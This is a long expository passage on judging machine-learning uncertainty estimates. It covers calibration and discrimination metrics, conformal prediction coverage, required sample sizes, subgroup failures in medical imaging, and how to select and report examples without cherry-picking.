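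Comparing discrimination across models also requires care. Estienne and colleagues point out that models with different answers have different errors to detect. One model may have a higher AUROC because its errors are easier to recognise, even if its confidence estimates are no better.

### Counting the confident errors

Some statistics count exactly the cases that a showcase leaves out. In *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, Mukhoti and Gal (2018) start from the idea that a model should be accurate when it is confident. An unsure model may be right or wrong. They sort predictions into four groups by whether each is accurate or inaccurate and certain or uncertain, and then calculate two frequencies:

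accurate given certain = accurate and certain ÷ all certain

uncertain given inaccurate = uncertain and inaccurate ÷ all inaccurate

Two useful statistics are the share of confident predictions that are right and the share of errors for which the model gave a warning. Confident errors count in the denominator of both, so more of them lowers both shares. A typical showcase leaves them out, because it contains only confident predictions that were right and errors that came with a warning.

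In the example of 1,000 answers, suppose "certain" means 95% confidence. Then 540 of the 600 certain answers (90%) are right, and 160 of the 220 errors (73%) have lower confidence. If 75% confidence also counts as certain, these frequencies fall to 83% and 32%. Both depend heavily on the cut-off, and Mukhoti and Gal plot them for a range of cut-offs. If every answer counts as uncertain, every error is flagged, but so is every correct answer, so the flags don't help a user tell them apart.

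Mukhoti and Gal tested three versions of a network that labels street scenes. They divided each picture into patches of four by four pixels. They called a patch accurate if the network labelled more than half of its pixels correctly, and uncertain if its uncertainty was above the average for the test pictures.

| Version of the network | Accurate given certain | Uncertain given inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
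| Standard | 95.3% | 70.7% |
| With dropout | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| With tuned dropout | 99.1% | 91.4% |

The standard network failed to flag about 29% of its inaccurate patches as uncertain, compared with 9% for the network with tuned dropout. For either network, one could probably find images in which the errors line up with the uncertain areas.

The first frequency can be high simply because a network is accurate. If Mukhoti and Gal pooled the patches from all the pictures, their figures imply that about 90% of the standard network's patches were accurate and about 61% were certain. Marking the same share of patches certain at random would have given frequencies of about 90% and 39%. The standard network did better on both, but its 95.3% on the first was only about 5 points higher than random marking would have given.

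After temperature scaling, the three networks had almost the same calibration, with expected calibration errors between 0.016 and 0.018. Mukhoti and Gal also show four example pictures, including some where the network mistakes a truck for a bus and is uncertain about the mislabelled pixels. These pictures help explain the method, and the counts let readers compare the networks.

*Uncertainty Quality of VGGT* (Hillemann, Langendörfer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same frequencies for a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. It counts a point as accurate if it is within a millimetre of the real surface, and as certain if its uncertainty is below the median. The model can locate points in two ways. With the better one, 80.6% of the certain points were accurate, and 61.2% of the inaccurate points were uncertain. With the other, the figures were 48.5% and 53.9%.

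Half of the points are uncertain by definition, so random uncertainty values would have flagged about 50% of the inaccurate ones. Both methods did only modestly better. Hillemann and colleagues conclude that users can't simply remove the inaccurate points by filtering out the uncertain ones.

Hillemann and colleagues' pictures are also more informative than a typical showcase because they colour every point by its group. The confident errors, in red, appear on the roof of a miniature building and on a snowman's hat. The model was also very uncertain about the building's windows, although its accuracy there was only slightly below average, so a picture of the windows alone could have been mistaken for evidence of caution. Hillemann and colleagues suspect that the model had learned that glass is difficult, but these windows contained no real glass.

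### How many ranges it takes to check coverage

The standard error of the measured coverage is the typical distance between the measured and true coverage. If the true coverage of a model's ranges is 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ n), where n is the number of ranges.

| Ranges checked | Standard error | Where the measured coverage usually falls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 points | 70% to 100% |
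| 100 | 3 points | 84% to 96% |
| 1,000 | 1 point | 88% to 92% |

A figure with ten randomly chosen ranges provides little evidence about whether a model's coverage is 90%. The probability that at least nine of the ten contain the true value is 74% if coverage is 90%, and 24% if it is only 75%, so that result is only about three times as likely at the higher coverage. With 100 ranges, the two would be easy to tell apart, because a model with 75% coverage would rarely have even 84 ranges that contain the true value.

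The model with 75% coverage might be acceptable if its stated level were only 75%. Researchers can check coverage at several levels at once by plotting each stated level against the measured coverage, much as in a reliability diagram.

In *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made a related check on models for nuclear reactors. The models predict the level of heating at which boiling water suddenly becomes much worse at carrying heat away, which can damage the fuel. Furlong and colleagues divided each prediction's error by the standard deviation the model gave it, and compared the results with a bell curve. If the stated uncertainties are right, about 68% of the errors should be within one standard deviation and 95% within two.

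The most accurate model, a group of neural networks combined with an older physics formula, had an average error of 1.8%. Bayesian neural networks had slightly larger errors but better calibration. Furlong and colleagues call checking uncertainty estimates an "often overlooked" step.

### Three squirrels and a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into sets of possible answers, with a mathematical guarantee that the sets contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Hand-picked examples can accompany this guarantee of coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) introduces the method with three photographs of fox squirrels, each harder to recognise than the last, and shows the set of labels the method produced for each.

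The method needs some labelled photographs that the model did not see during training. For each one, the user subtracts the probability that the model gave to the true label from 1, which gives a score that is high when the model was badly wrong. The user then finds a threshold that about 90% of these scores do not exceed. For a new photograph, the set includes every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, for example, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 10%.

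To see why this works, suppose there are nine labelled photographs and the threshold is the highest of their scores. If a new photograph comes from the same source, its true label's score is as likely as any of the other nine to be the highest, so it has a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding the threshold. Otherwise, the new photograph's set contains the true label. With n labelled photographs, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up and counting from the lowest.

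This argument does not require the model to be good. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as making no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. But the basic guarantee in Angelopoulos and Bates assumes that the labelled cases and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution. The guarantee no longer holds if the user sets the threshold with clear photographs and then applies it to dark ones, or if someone chooses the labelled photographs because the model did well on them.

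The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled photographs, and any particular set may give a threshold that is a little too high or too low. With 1,000 labelled photographs, the true coverage of a 90% procedure is typically between 88% and 92%, and with 100 it is usually between about 84% and 95%. The guarantee holds for photographs on average, so coverage can be much lower for some groups of photographs.

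Coverage doesn't make prediction sets useful. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee would hold even if the scores were random noise. With 1,000 possible labels, each set would contain about 900 of them, chosen at random. The sets would include the right label 90% of the time, but the user would learn almost nothing from them.

The three squirrel photographs show that the sets can be small for easy photographs and larger for hard ones, which the guarantee does not ensure. They can't establish how often this happens. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend plotting the sizes of all the sets and checking that the large ones belong to hard cases. To check coverage, they suggest splitting the data at random at least 100 times, using one part to set the threshold and the other to measure coverage. The average coverage should be close to 90%.

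### How many successes in a row

Even if three flawless examples were a random sample of the model's answers, they couldn't rule out an error rate of 63% by the usual 95% standard. A model with that error rate would still get all three right about 5% of the time, because 0.37³ ≈ 0.05.

If n randomly chosen answers are all correct, the highest error rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for large n.

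| Random answers, all right | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 successes in a row. With one error, the sample has to grow to 473, and with two errors, to 628. Many test sets are too small for such claims. Even a perfect result on 62 random images, the median size of the MICCAI segmentation test sets, would be compatible with an error rate of almost 5%.

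These figures apply to the group of answers sampled. A claim about answers given with 99% confidence needs a random sample of 299 such answers, and a sample of 299 from the whole test set may contain far too few of them.

A perfectly calibrated model would usually fail this test. If 1% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence are wrong, it has only a 5% chance of getting 299 of them right in a row. A model with an error rate of 0.1% would pass about 74% of the time. A test is likely to show that the error rate is below some limit only if the true rate is well below it or the sample is much larger.

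Measuring calibration in the middle of the confidence scale also takes many cases. If about 80% of the answers at some level of confidence are right, estimating that share to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 answers, and estimating it to within two takes about 1,540. A reliability diagram with ten bins, each with an equal number of answers, would need ten times as many.

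## Where averages mislead and examples help

Even when a test set is large enough to measure a model's calibration precisely, a summary statistic can hide serious faults because it pools cases that may differ in ways users care about, such as different patients or different parts of an image. This is the best argument against relying on statistics alone, and it comes mostly from researchers who use them.

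### Good calibration overall, poor calibration for most patients

Jungo and Reyes (2019), in *Assessing Reliability and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Medical Image Segmentation*, trained networks to outline tumours in brain scans and lesions in photographs of skin. They estimated the networks' uncertainty in five ways and tested the estimates on brain scans from 160 patients and on 600 skin images. When they pooled all the pixels in a data set, the reliability diagram showed good calibration. They also checked calibration separately for each patient or skin image.

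| Confidence for the individual patient or image | Brain tumours | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | about 28% | about 46% |
| Too high | about 32% | about 18% |
| Roughly right | about 40% | about 36% |

Confidence was miscalibrated for about six in ten patients in each data set. Switching to another method of estimating uncertainty would have helped little, because the methods mostly agreed on individual patients. The paper gives no cut-off for counting a patient's confidence estimate as miscalibrated, so the exact shares matter less than the fact that both kinds of error were common.

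Suppose a network gives 80% confidence to 1,000 pixels in each of two patients' scans. It is right on 950 of them in the first scan and 650 in the second, so its confidence is 15 points too low for the first patient and 15 points too high for the second. The expected calibration error pools all the answers in a confidence bin before measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy. Across both scans the network is right on 1,600 of 2,000 pixels, or exactly 80%, so the opposite errors cancel and the calibration error is zero.

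Calculating the error for each patient and then averaging avoids this problem, and would give 15 points in the example. But this average can still make a network look better than it is if most of each image is easy. For their plain network, Jungo and Reyes report an average per-patient error of 0.9% on brain scans and 7.3% on skin images, and they attribute the difference to the larger amount of background in the brain scans. Another method, which estimates the noise in each image, had an error of only 1.1% on the brain scans, but its uncertain areas hardly overlapped with its mistakes (0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for the plain network).

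### Groups that average coverage can hide

Coverage has the same weakness. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) describes a hypothetical skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are Black. If the prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 92% of the white patients and 62% of the Black patients, average coverage is 90.5%, which meets a 90% target. The average could still meet that target if a group that made up 5% of patients had no coverage and everyone else had about 95%. Larger groups have more protection. For example, coverage for a group that makes up half of the patients can't fall below 80% while the average is 90%.

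The clinic is hypothetical, but Mehrtens and colleagues found a similar pattern in real photographs of seven skin conditions. Coverage was above the target for ordinary moles, the most common condition, and below it for the other six, including melanoma.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasts of brain and memory measurements in Alzheimer's research, one to four years ahead. One model's ranges were meant to have 90% coverage, but achieved 90.6% for men and only 82.5% for people with severe dementia scores. The second figure comes from just 40 visits, and ranges with true coverage of 90% would do at least that badly about one time in ten. The wider pattern is stronger evidence. Across groups at high clinical risk, coverage averaged 6.1 points below target (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). Across groups defined by sex, age, education or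 race, the average shortfall was zero, even though coverage for people aged 80 or over was about five points too low.

Setting the ranges separately for each group could help, but each group needs enough patients. With four earlier patients in a group, even a range set by their largest error has only 80% coverage, and reaching 95% takes 19 patients. Zhong and colleagues tried both common and separate ranges for 68 combinations of high-risk group, model and target. In 57 of them, coverage was more than a percentage point too low with at least one of the two approaches.

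Their correction, which pools data more cleverly, restored coverage to the target for nearly every high-risk group, but it made the 90% ranges about twice as wide for people with severe dementia scores. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in other methods, which often improve coverage for a neglected group by producing much larger prediction sets.

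A few hand-picked forecasts would not have revealed any of these shortfalls. The researchers found them by dividing the data into groups and counting within each one. The usual way to correct a misleading average is to compute a separate average for each group, but someone has to think of the right groups first.

### The same AUROC, but very different confidence about the tumour

Good discrimination over a whole image can also hide a fault in the part that matters. In *Confidence is Not Reliability*, Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026) compared two networks on scans of 126 brain-tumour patients. They ran each network 20 times per scan with dropout on and averaged the probabilities. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the average, which is zero at a probability of 0% or 100% and highest at 50%.

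The networks differed most on the enhancing tumour, the part that shows up with a contrast agent and that doctors use to judge whether treatment is working. The overlap values in the table are Dice scores, which equal 1 when the network's outline matches the correct one exactly.

| | SegResNet | UNet-Res |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of uncertainty for finding errors | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| Overlap for the enhancing tumour | 0.918 | 0.714 |
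| Average entropy for the enhancing tumour | 0.336 | 0.054 |

UNet-Res was much less accurate on the enhancing tumour, and its uncertainty was much lower. Its entropy of 0.054 is about what a network would have if it assigned 99% probability to one answer at every point. UNet-Res's uncertainty was just as low for patients whose enhancing tumour it outlined badly as for those whose tumour it outlined well.

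AUROC did not reveal this because nearly all the right answers are in areas that obviously contain no tumour. Suppose that 98% of the right answers are in such areas and every error has higher uncertainty than they do. Even if uncertainty were useless for telling errors from the other 2% of right answers, the AUROC would be 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. *When Uncertainty Fails to Localize Error* (2026) cites a similar result for prostate scans, where uncertainty correlated much less strongly with error within the prostate than across the whole image.

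Wong and colleagues also report a calibration error of 0.915 for UNet-Res on the enhancing tumour, but this number is doubtful. In their reliability diagram, about 40% of the points were really tumour at almost every predicted probability, which would limit the gap to about 0.6. They also included points with a predicted probability below 10% only if they really were tumour, so every point counted in that range was a miss. This selection made the network look worse. The low entropy is better evidence of overconfidence.

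Neither network was better in every respect. UNet-Res had a lower calibration error for the whole tumour, 0.091 compared with SegResNet's 0.232. But SegResNet's uncertainty was useful for choosing which patients' scans to double-check. Its median overlap for the whole tumour was 0.835 in the most uncertain quarter of patients and 0.925 in the least uncertain quarter.

### What calibration does not do

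*What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, a 2026 blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that researchers often credit calibration with something it can't do. They say that a calibrated model will warn a doctor when it is likely to be wrong, but that depends on discrimination, the model's ability to give correct predictions higher confidence than wrong ones. The post's examples all use a classifier that is right on half of its images, with different ways of assigning confidence.

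| Confidence in the two halves of the images | Accuracy in each half | Calibrated? | Accuracy after rejecting the less confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | Yes | 50% |
| 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% | Yes | 60% |
| 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Yes | 80% |
| 90% and 70% | 80% and 20% | No | 80% |

In the first row, both halves have the same confidence, so the user can only reject images at random. The last version's confidence numbers are badly wrong, but it works as well as the third if someone has labelled images to use in choosing the cut-off. A user who wanted 80% accuracy and took the last version's numbers literally would accept every image, because the stated confidence averages 80%, but would get 50% accuracy.

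Calibration is useful for predicting average results. A bank with calibrated default probabilities can estimate its profit on new loans before any are repaid. But if the probabilities don't separate good borrowers from bad ones, the bank may learn only that it can't make money.

The constant 50% is another case of errors cancelling. If the classifier is right on 80% of one kind of image and 20% of another, a confidence of 50% is 30 points too low for the first kind and 30 points too high for the second. Checking calibration within each kind would reveal both errors. The essay treats calibration and discrimination as independent, which is true when calibration is measured over a whole test set. But as the groups within which a model must be calibrated get smaller, the model must do more to separate easy cases from hard ones.

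### Choosing the metric after seeing the results

An author who reports statistics can still choose which ones to report. Wibbeke, Schönfisch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, compared 13 metrics for models that predict numbers. They trained small networks on 16 real data sets, applied four standard corrections to the networks' uncertainty estimates, and noted which metrics changed by more than 3%. For nearly every combination of data set and correction, at least one metric improved while another got worse.

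Such disagreement doesn't prove that a metric is faulty. The 13 metrics included the average prediction error and a measure of how narrow the stated uncertainty was, neither of which measures calibration. If a correction widens ranges that were too narrow, coverage improves but the ranges become less precise, so two metrics can correctly show opposite changes.

Wibbeke and colleagues tested which metrics could be trusted by simulating predictions with known uncertainty and then introducing errors. When they multiplied every stated standard deviation by 0.9, metrics that compare stated and actual frequencies almost always gave worse scores, but most proper scoring rules did not. When they multiplied the predictions by 0.9, most of the proper scoring rules gave better scores.

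Wibbeke and colleagues count this as a mistake, but the improvement may have been real. Multiplying a noisy prediction by 0.9 introduces a bias but also shrinks the noise by a tenth, so the average squared error falls whenever the true value is less than about 4.4 times the standard deviation of the noise. The experiment is therefore better evidence that metrics conflict than of which metric to trust.

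They recommend two metrics and at least 500 to 1,000 test cases. One metric, the coverage width-based criterion, multiplies the average width of the ranges by a penalty if coverage is too low, and the author sets the strength of the penalty. If 95% ranges cover only 93% of cases, the multiplier is 3.7 at the strength used in the study (50) and 2.2 at a strength of 10. An author who commits to this metric in advance can therefore still adjust the result by changing the strength.

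Choosing which metrics to report can thus introduce the same selection bias as choosing which predictions to show. Suppose a correction does nothing useful and each metric has an even chance of improving. An author with 13 independent metrics could almost always find one that improved. Many of the metrics overlap, but even with only three independent ones, the author would have an 87.5% chance of finding an improvement.

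Readers are still better off with a hand-picked metric than with hand-picked examples. Researchers have about a dozen metrics to choose from, rather than thousands of predictions, and a reader who knows the field can ask why a common metric is missing. Even a favourable metric covers every case in the test set, including those where the model's uncertainty estimates were poor.

### Confidence far from the training data

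Statistics describe only the kinds of cases in the test set, and users may encounter other kinds. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested six methods on artificial data. Each case was a point on a plane and belonged to one of two classes, and the probability of each class depended on the point's distance from the centre. Because they had generated the data, they knew the true probabilities.

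All six methods were fairly well calibrated where training points were plentiful, up to about 20 or 30 units from the centre. Grefsrud and colleagues then tried points 80 to 120 units away and others 700 to 1,000 units away. The four methods based on neural networks mostly gave extreme probabilities with almost no uncertainty. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that bases each prediction on a new point's similarity to the training points, gave probabilities close to 50% with high uncertainty.

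The networks behaved this way because they used ReLU, a common building block that makes a network's raw score change along a straight line once the input is far enough from the training data. The network therefore becomes more certain as the input moves further away. If the score is one tenth of the distance, for example, the usual conversion gives a probability of 88% at 20 units and 99.995% at 100 units.

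A calibration score for the whole test set barely reflects this, because few test points are far out. A score for the outlying test points alone can also mislead. On one of the two data sets, the networks' extrapolations happened to match the true frequencies almost perfectly. The networks were therefore better calibrated on those points than the more cautious Gaussian process, even though they had little evidence for their confidence.

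Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from such simple data. They also tried many other network settings. The networks that gave less extreme probabilities far from the training data had usually learned the task badly, though replacing ReLU sometimes helped.

Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021) had already shown the problem with an even simpler test in *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. They placed two tight clusters of 200 points each on a plane, trained several models to tell the clusters apart, and mapped each model's uncertainty over the surrounding area. The Gaussian process was uncertain everywhere far from the clusters, while a network with dropout and a Bayesian neural network were uncertain only along the boundary between the classes. These two networks confidently labeled points far behind either cluster, although the training data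 contained nothing like them.

The researchers built the map as an example that would make popular methods fail, but it is much better evidence than a showcase because it includes every point in the area, so nobody could leave out inconvenient ones. A single clear failure is also enough to refute the general claim that these methods are unsure about unfamiliar inputs. The map doesn't show how often they fail, however. In another test in the same paper, a network with dropout that had learned only the digits 0 and 1 did recognise the digits 2 to 9 as unfamiliar.

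### The case for looking at pictures

*A review of uncertainty quantification in medical image analysis* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) examines 301 papers and calls visual inspection a valuable addition to statistics. Researchers can use it to check whether a model is uncertain about the cases that a person would find uncertain. Like Lambert and colleagues, Huang and colleagues stress that there is no true uncertainty to compare estimates with.

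Inspection doesn't solve this problem, because a radiologist looking at an uncertainty map doesn't know the true probability that a spot is tumour either. They can only compare the map with their own sense of what is difficult. Simulated data like Grefsrud and colleagues' do provide true probabilities, but the results may not apply to real scans.

However, experts can notice patterns that common statistics miss. *Spatially-Aware Evaluation of Segmentation Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the usual metrics don't distinguish scattered specks of uncertainty from a continuous band along a tumour's edge if both predict errors equally well. A doctor correcting the outline would probably find the band much more useful. Such patterns can also be measured. *Better than Average* (2026) proposes scores for how far a map's uncertainty is concentrated in clusters, along edges or in patchy areas.

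Uncertainty along a tumour's edge, which looks sensible to a radiologist, is weak evidence that a network's uncertainty estimates are reliable, because almost any network would show it. The network gives high probabilities of tumour inside its outline and low ones outside, so the probability normally passes through 50% near the outline's edge. This produces a ring of uncertainty around whatever outline the network drew, even a wrong one.

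The argument for inspection also assumes that a model is likely to get a case wrong if it looks ambiguous to a person. Liu and colleagues' experiments with digits partly test a related assumption, that a model will be unsure about any image it ought to find difficult. They blended a handwritten 0 and a handwritten 1, pixel by pixel. Half-and-half blends look ambiguous, and every method was highly uncertain about them. Liu and colleagues then extrapolated beyond the two originals, for instance by doubling the brightness of the 1 and subtracting the 0. The training data contained no such images, but only the Gaussian process was uncertain about them. A figure with only the half-and-half blends would have made all the methods look equally good. The test can't measure error rates, because these artificial images have no correct label.

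In medical scans, too, an uncertainty map can show where experts would disagree without showing where the model is wrong. According to Wong and colleagues, Czolbe and others found in 2021 that a model's uncertainty follows disagreement between human observers. Wong and colleagues take this to suggest that, for truly ambiguous cases, using uncertainty to choose which ones to examine may be no better than choosing at random.

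A model's uncertainty estimates can match human judgement and still miss most of the model's errors. Suppose experts find 100 of 1,000 scans ambiguous, and a model is wrong on 20% of those and 5% of the rest. The model is four times as likely to be wrong on an ambiguous scan, so the experts' judgement does help predict errors. But the model makes 20 errors on the ambiguous scans and 45 on the clear ones. If its uncertainty matched the experts' judgement perfectly, it would look excellent on inspection but give no warning of the errors on clear scans, which are 69% of the total.

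Individual cases are most useful when they reveal a kind of failure nobody had thought to measure. Wong and colleagues show a patient whose tumour UNet-Res outlined very badly, with an overlap of only 0.552. The network's average entropy was about three times as high for this patient as for one it had outlined well, which would improve its score on a statistic comparing patients. But in the picture, the uncertain area is away from the main error, so a doctor who followed the map would check the wrong part of the scan. A researcher who has seen this picture can then count how many of the 126 patients had misplaced uncertainty.

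## How to choose and report examples so that they count as evidence

Computing statistics over a whole test set requires grading every answer, which can be expensive, and readers often want to see a few answers even when the statistics exist. Examples can count as evidence if readers know the selection rule and can work out which examples it would have produced with a worse model. The table compares six rules.

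| Selection rule | What a reader may infer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Author's free choice | The behaviour happens at least once | How often it happens |
| Best of a stated number | A rough lower limit on how often it happens | What a typical answer looks like |
| Most and least confident answers | How the model does at the two ends of its confidence range | Everything in between |
| Random within confidence bands | Accuracy at each level of confidence, and overall accuracy after weighting | Rare failures |
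| Random from the whole pool | Overall accuracy | Accuracy at levels of confidence that the model seldom uses |
| Critic's choice | The failure happens at least once | How often it happens |

Hand-picked examples can produce the same figure as randomly drawn ones, but with models A and B, the random draw favoured the hypothesis that confidence is informative by 50 to 1, while the hand-picked examples hardly favoured it.

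A search for failures that finds none can be better evidence than a set of hand-picked successes, but only if the search is long. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a confident error. A critic who checks 500 random answers has a 61% chance of finding none of these errors, while one who checks 5,000 has a chance of less than 1%. Critics should therefore report how many answers they checked, even if they found no errors.

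### Stating the number of tries

A well-known example of the "best of a stated number" rule is OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which introduced the language model GPT-2. It showed eight of the model's continuations of human-written openings and labelled each with the number of tries it took. Three were first tries, and one about Miley Cyrus shoplifting was a second try. An essay on the American Civil War took five tries, and a news story about English-speaking unicorns took ten. A speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a rant against recycling took 25 each. The eight texts took 70 tries in total.

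These labels greatly affect how much evidence the texts provide. Suppose a reader wonders whether GPT-2 writes a good text half of the time or only one time in twenty. A good text on the first try favours the higher rate by 10 to 1. At least one good text in 25 tries favours it by only 1.4 to 1, because that result is almost certain at the higher rate but still has a probability of 0.72 at the lower one.

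Labelling each sample with its number of tries limits the author's choice among texts with the same opening, but not the choice of openings. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that it had hand-picked the samples, and called this "meta-cherry-picking". It also gave an estimate that went beyond the eight samples. GPT-2 seemed able to write a reasonable text about half of the time on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical subjects.

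The accompanying paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), labels the unicorn story a "cherry pick of 10 samples". Its appendix also has several pages of continuations of randomly chosen web pages, captioned as not cherry-picked. These are less impressive. In one, GPT-2 dates the battle of Poitiers, where a Frankish army stopped a Muslim one in 732, to March 1189. Three months after the announcement, OpenAI released about 250,000 outputs for each combination of model size and setting, so readers could draw their own samples.

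### Why authors may select on confidence but not on correctness

Calibration concerns how often answers with a given confidence are correct, so it should also hold for a random sample of those answers. It doesn't imply anything as simple about the confidence of wrong answers. The table shows a perfectly calibrated model.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 570 | 30 |
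| 75% | 300 | 225 | 75 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Someone who reads only the model's wrong answers, or only its right ones, may misjudge how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The 155 wrong answers have an average confidence of 71%, which could make the model seem badly overconfident, while the 845 right answers have an average of 87%, which could make it seem too cautious.

Judging models by their errors alone also favors models that always state low confidence, even when most of their answers are right. Suppose a second model gives the same answers as the calibrated model but always states 10% confidence. On the 155 errors, its Brier score (where lower is better) is 0.01, compared with 0.53 for the calibrated model. On all 1,000 answers, its score is 0.69, compared with 0.11 for the calibrated model.

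*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in weather, economic and earthquake forecasting. The public tends to judge forecasters only after a disaster, so always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. An Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to prison for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A higher court later acquitted the scientists.

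Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the dilemma with a simulation in which each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and states it. A second forecaster always gives the long-run average. The "extremist" also knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes.

| Forecaster | Average error in all cases | Average error in the highest 5% of outcomes |
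|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Exceptionally high outcomes are usually partly due to luck, which an honest forecast can't include, so honest forecasts of them tend to be too low. The effect depends on how much luck is involved. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes more predictable, the perfect forecaster did best on the highest outcomes too.

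*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives a supermarket example. If someone checks the sales forecasts for items that sold nothing on a given day, every forecast will have been too high, because nobody can forecast negative sales. Many practitioners nevertheless expect a good forecast to match the outcome on average when they group cases by outcome. Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast and comparing each group's forecast with its average outcome, as in a reliability diagram.

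Authors can distort the picture without leaving out all the right answers. Suppose a share q of the answers at some confidence level are right, and an author shows every wrong answer but only a share s of the right ones. The share of right answers among those shown is then

sq ÷ (sq + 1 − q).

A calibrated model is right on about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. If an author shows all the wrong answers from this group but only one in ten of the right ones, about 47% of the answers shown are right, and the model looks far too confident. Lerch and colleagues cite a general formula for this effect and point out that it also describes the forecaster's best strategy. A model scored only on the answers shown would do best by stating 47% when the true chance is 90%. If the author instead drops nine in ten of all the answers in this group at random, about 90% of the remaining answers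 will still be right.

Measures of discrimination such as AUROC require sorting answers by correctness, and reading the errors is a good way to find out why a model fails. But it is a mistake to judge calibration from a group of answers that someone selected by outcome.

People who care most about extreme cases can choose a score that gives those cases more weight but still covers every case. Lerch and colleagues tried several such scores, designed so that honest forecasts do best. With one, the perfect forecaster's penalty was 0.018 and the extremist's was 0.575.

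### Reading 150 answers out of 10,000

Selecting on confidence is safe, so an author can decide in advance to read more of the answers at the confidence levels that matter most. Suppose a model has answered 10,000 questions and nobody has graded the answers. The author sorts the answers into three bands by confidence and grades 50 drawn at random from each band.

| Confidence band | Answers in the pool | Graded | Right | Share right | Standard error |
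|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,000 | 50 | 47 | 94% | 3.4 points |
| Medium | 3,000 | 50 | 36 | 72% | 6.3 points |
| Low | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 6.9 points |

In total, 103 of the 150 graded answers are right, or 69%. This is a poor estimate of the model's accuracy, because the low band supplies a third of the sample but only a tenth of the pool. The author has to weight each band by its size. If N is the size of the pool, Nᵢ the size of band i and pᵢ the share right in that band's sample, then

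estimated accuracy = Σ (Nᵢ ÷ N) × pᵢ = 0.6 × 94% + 0.3 × 72% + 0.1 × 40% = 82%.

The standard error in each band is √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ÷ nᵢ), where nᵢ is the number of answers graded in the band. To get the standard error of the overall estimate, the author multiplies each band's standard error by the band's weight, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root. The result is 2.9 percentage points, so the model's accuracy is probably between about 76% and 88%.

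A simple random sample of 150 answers would have had a similar overall standard error, 3.1 points. But it would have included only about 15 answers from the low band, with a standard error there of about 13 points. The banded sample makes the estimate for the low band much more precise and the estimate for the high band slightly less precise.

Forgetting the weights also makes confident errors look like a smaller share of all errors. Only three of the 47 errors in the sample, or 6%, are in the high band. Scaling up to the pool gives about 360 errors in the high band and 840 and 600 in the other two, so the high band has 20% of the total. The figure of 360 is very uncertain, because three errors in 50 answers are consistent with an error rate of about 1% to 17%, or roughly 75 to 1,000 confident errors in the pool.

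The sample is strong evidence of discrimination. The gap in accuracy between the high and low bands is 54 points, with a standard error of less than 8. If the model assigned confidence at random, a gap this large would almost never occur.

The sample is much weaker evidence about calibration. Suppose the average stated confidence in the three bands was 95%, 75% and 50%. The model then appears overconfident by 1, 3 and 10 points, but even the largest gap could easily be due to chance. If a calibrated model gave 50 answers at 50% confidence, it would get 20 or fewer right about one time in ten.

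The same sample can supply the printed examples. An author with room for six answers could print the first two drawn from each band, along with the band's size and how many of its answers were correct. Readers would see a few real answers and know how to weight them.

### Fixing the rule and repeating the draw

An author should write down the selection rule, including the borders of the confidence bands, before anyone grades the answers, because it is tempting to adjust the borders afterwards. Suppose the high band contains answers with more than 90% confidence, and the three errors found there all had confidence between 90% and 92%. The author could raise the border to 93% and report a high band with no errors in the sample.

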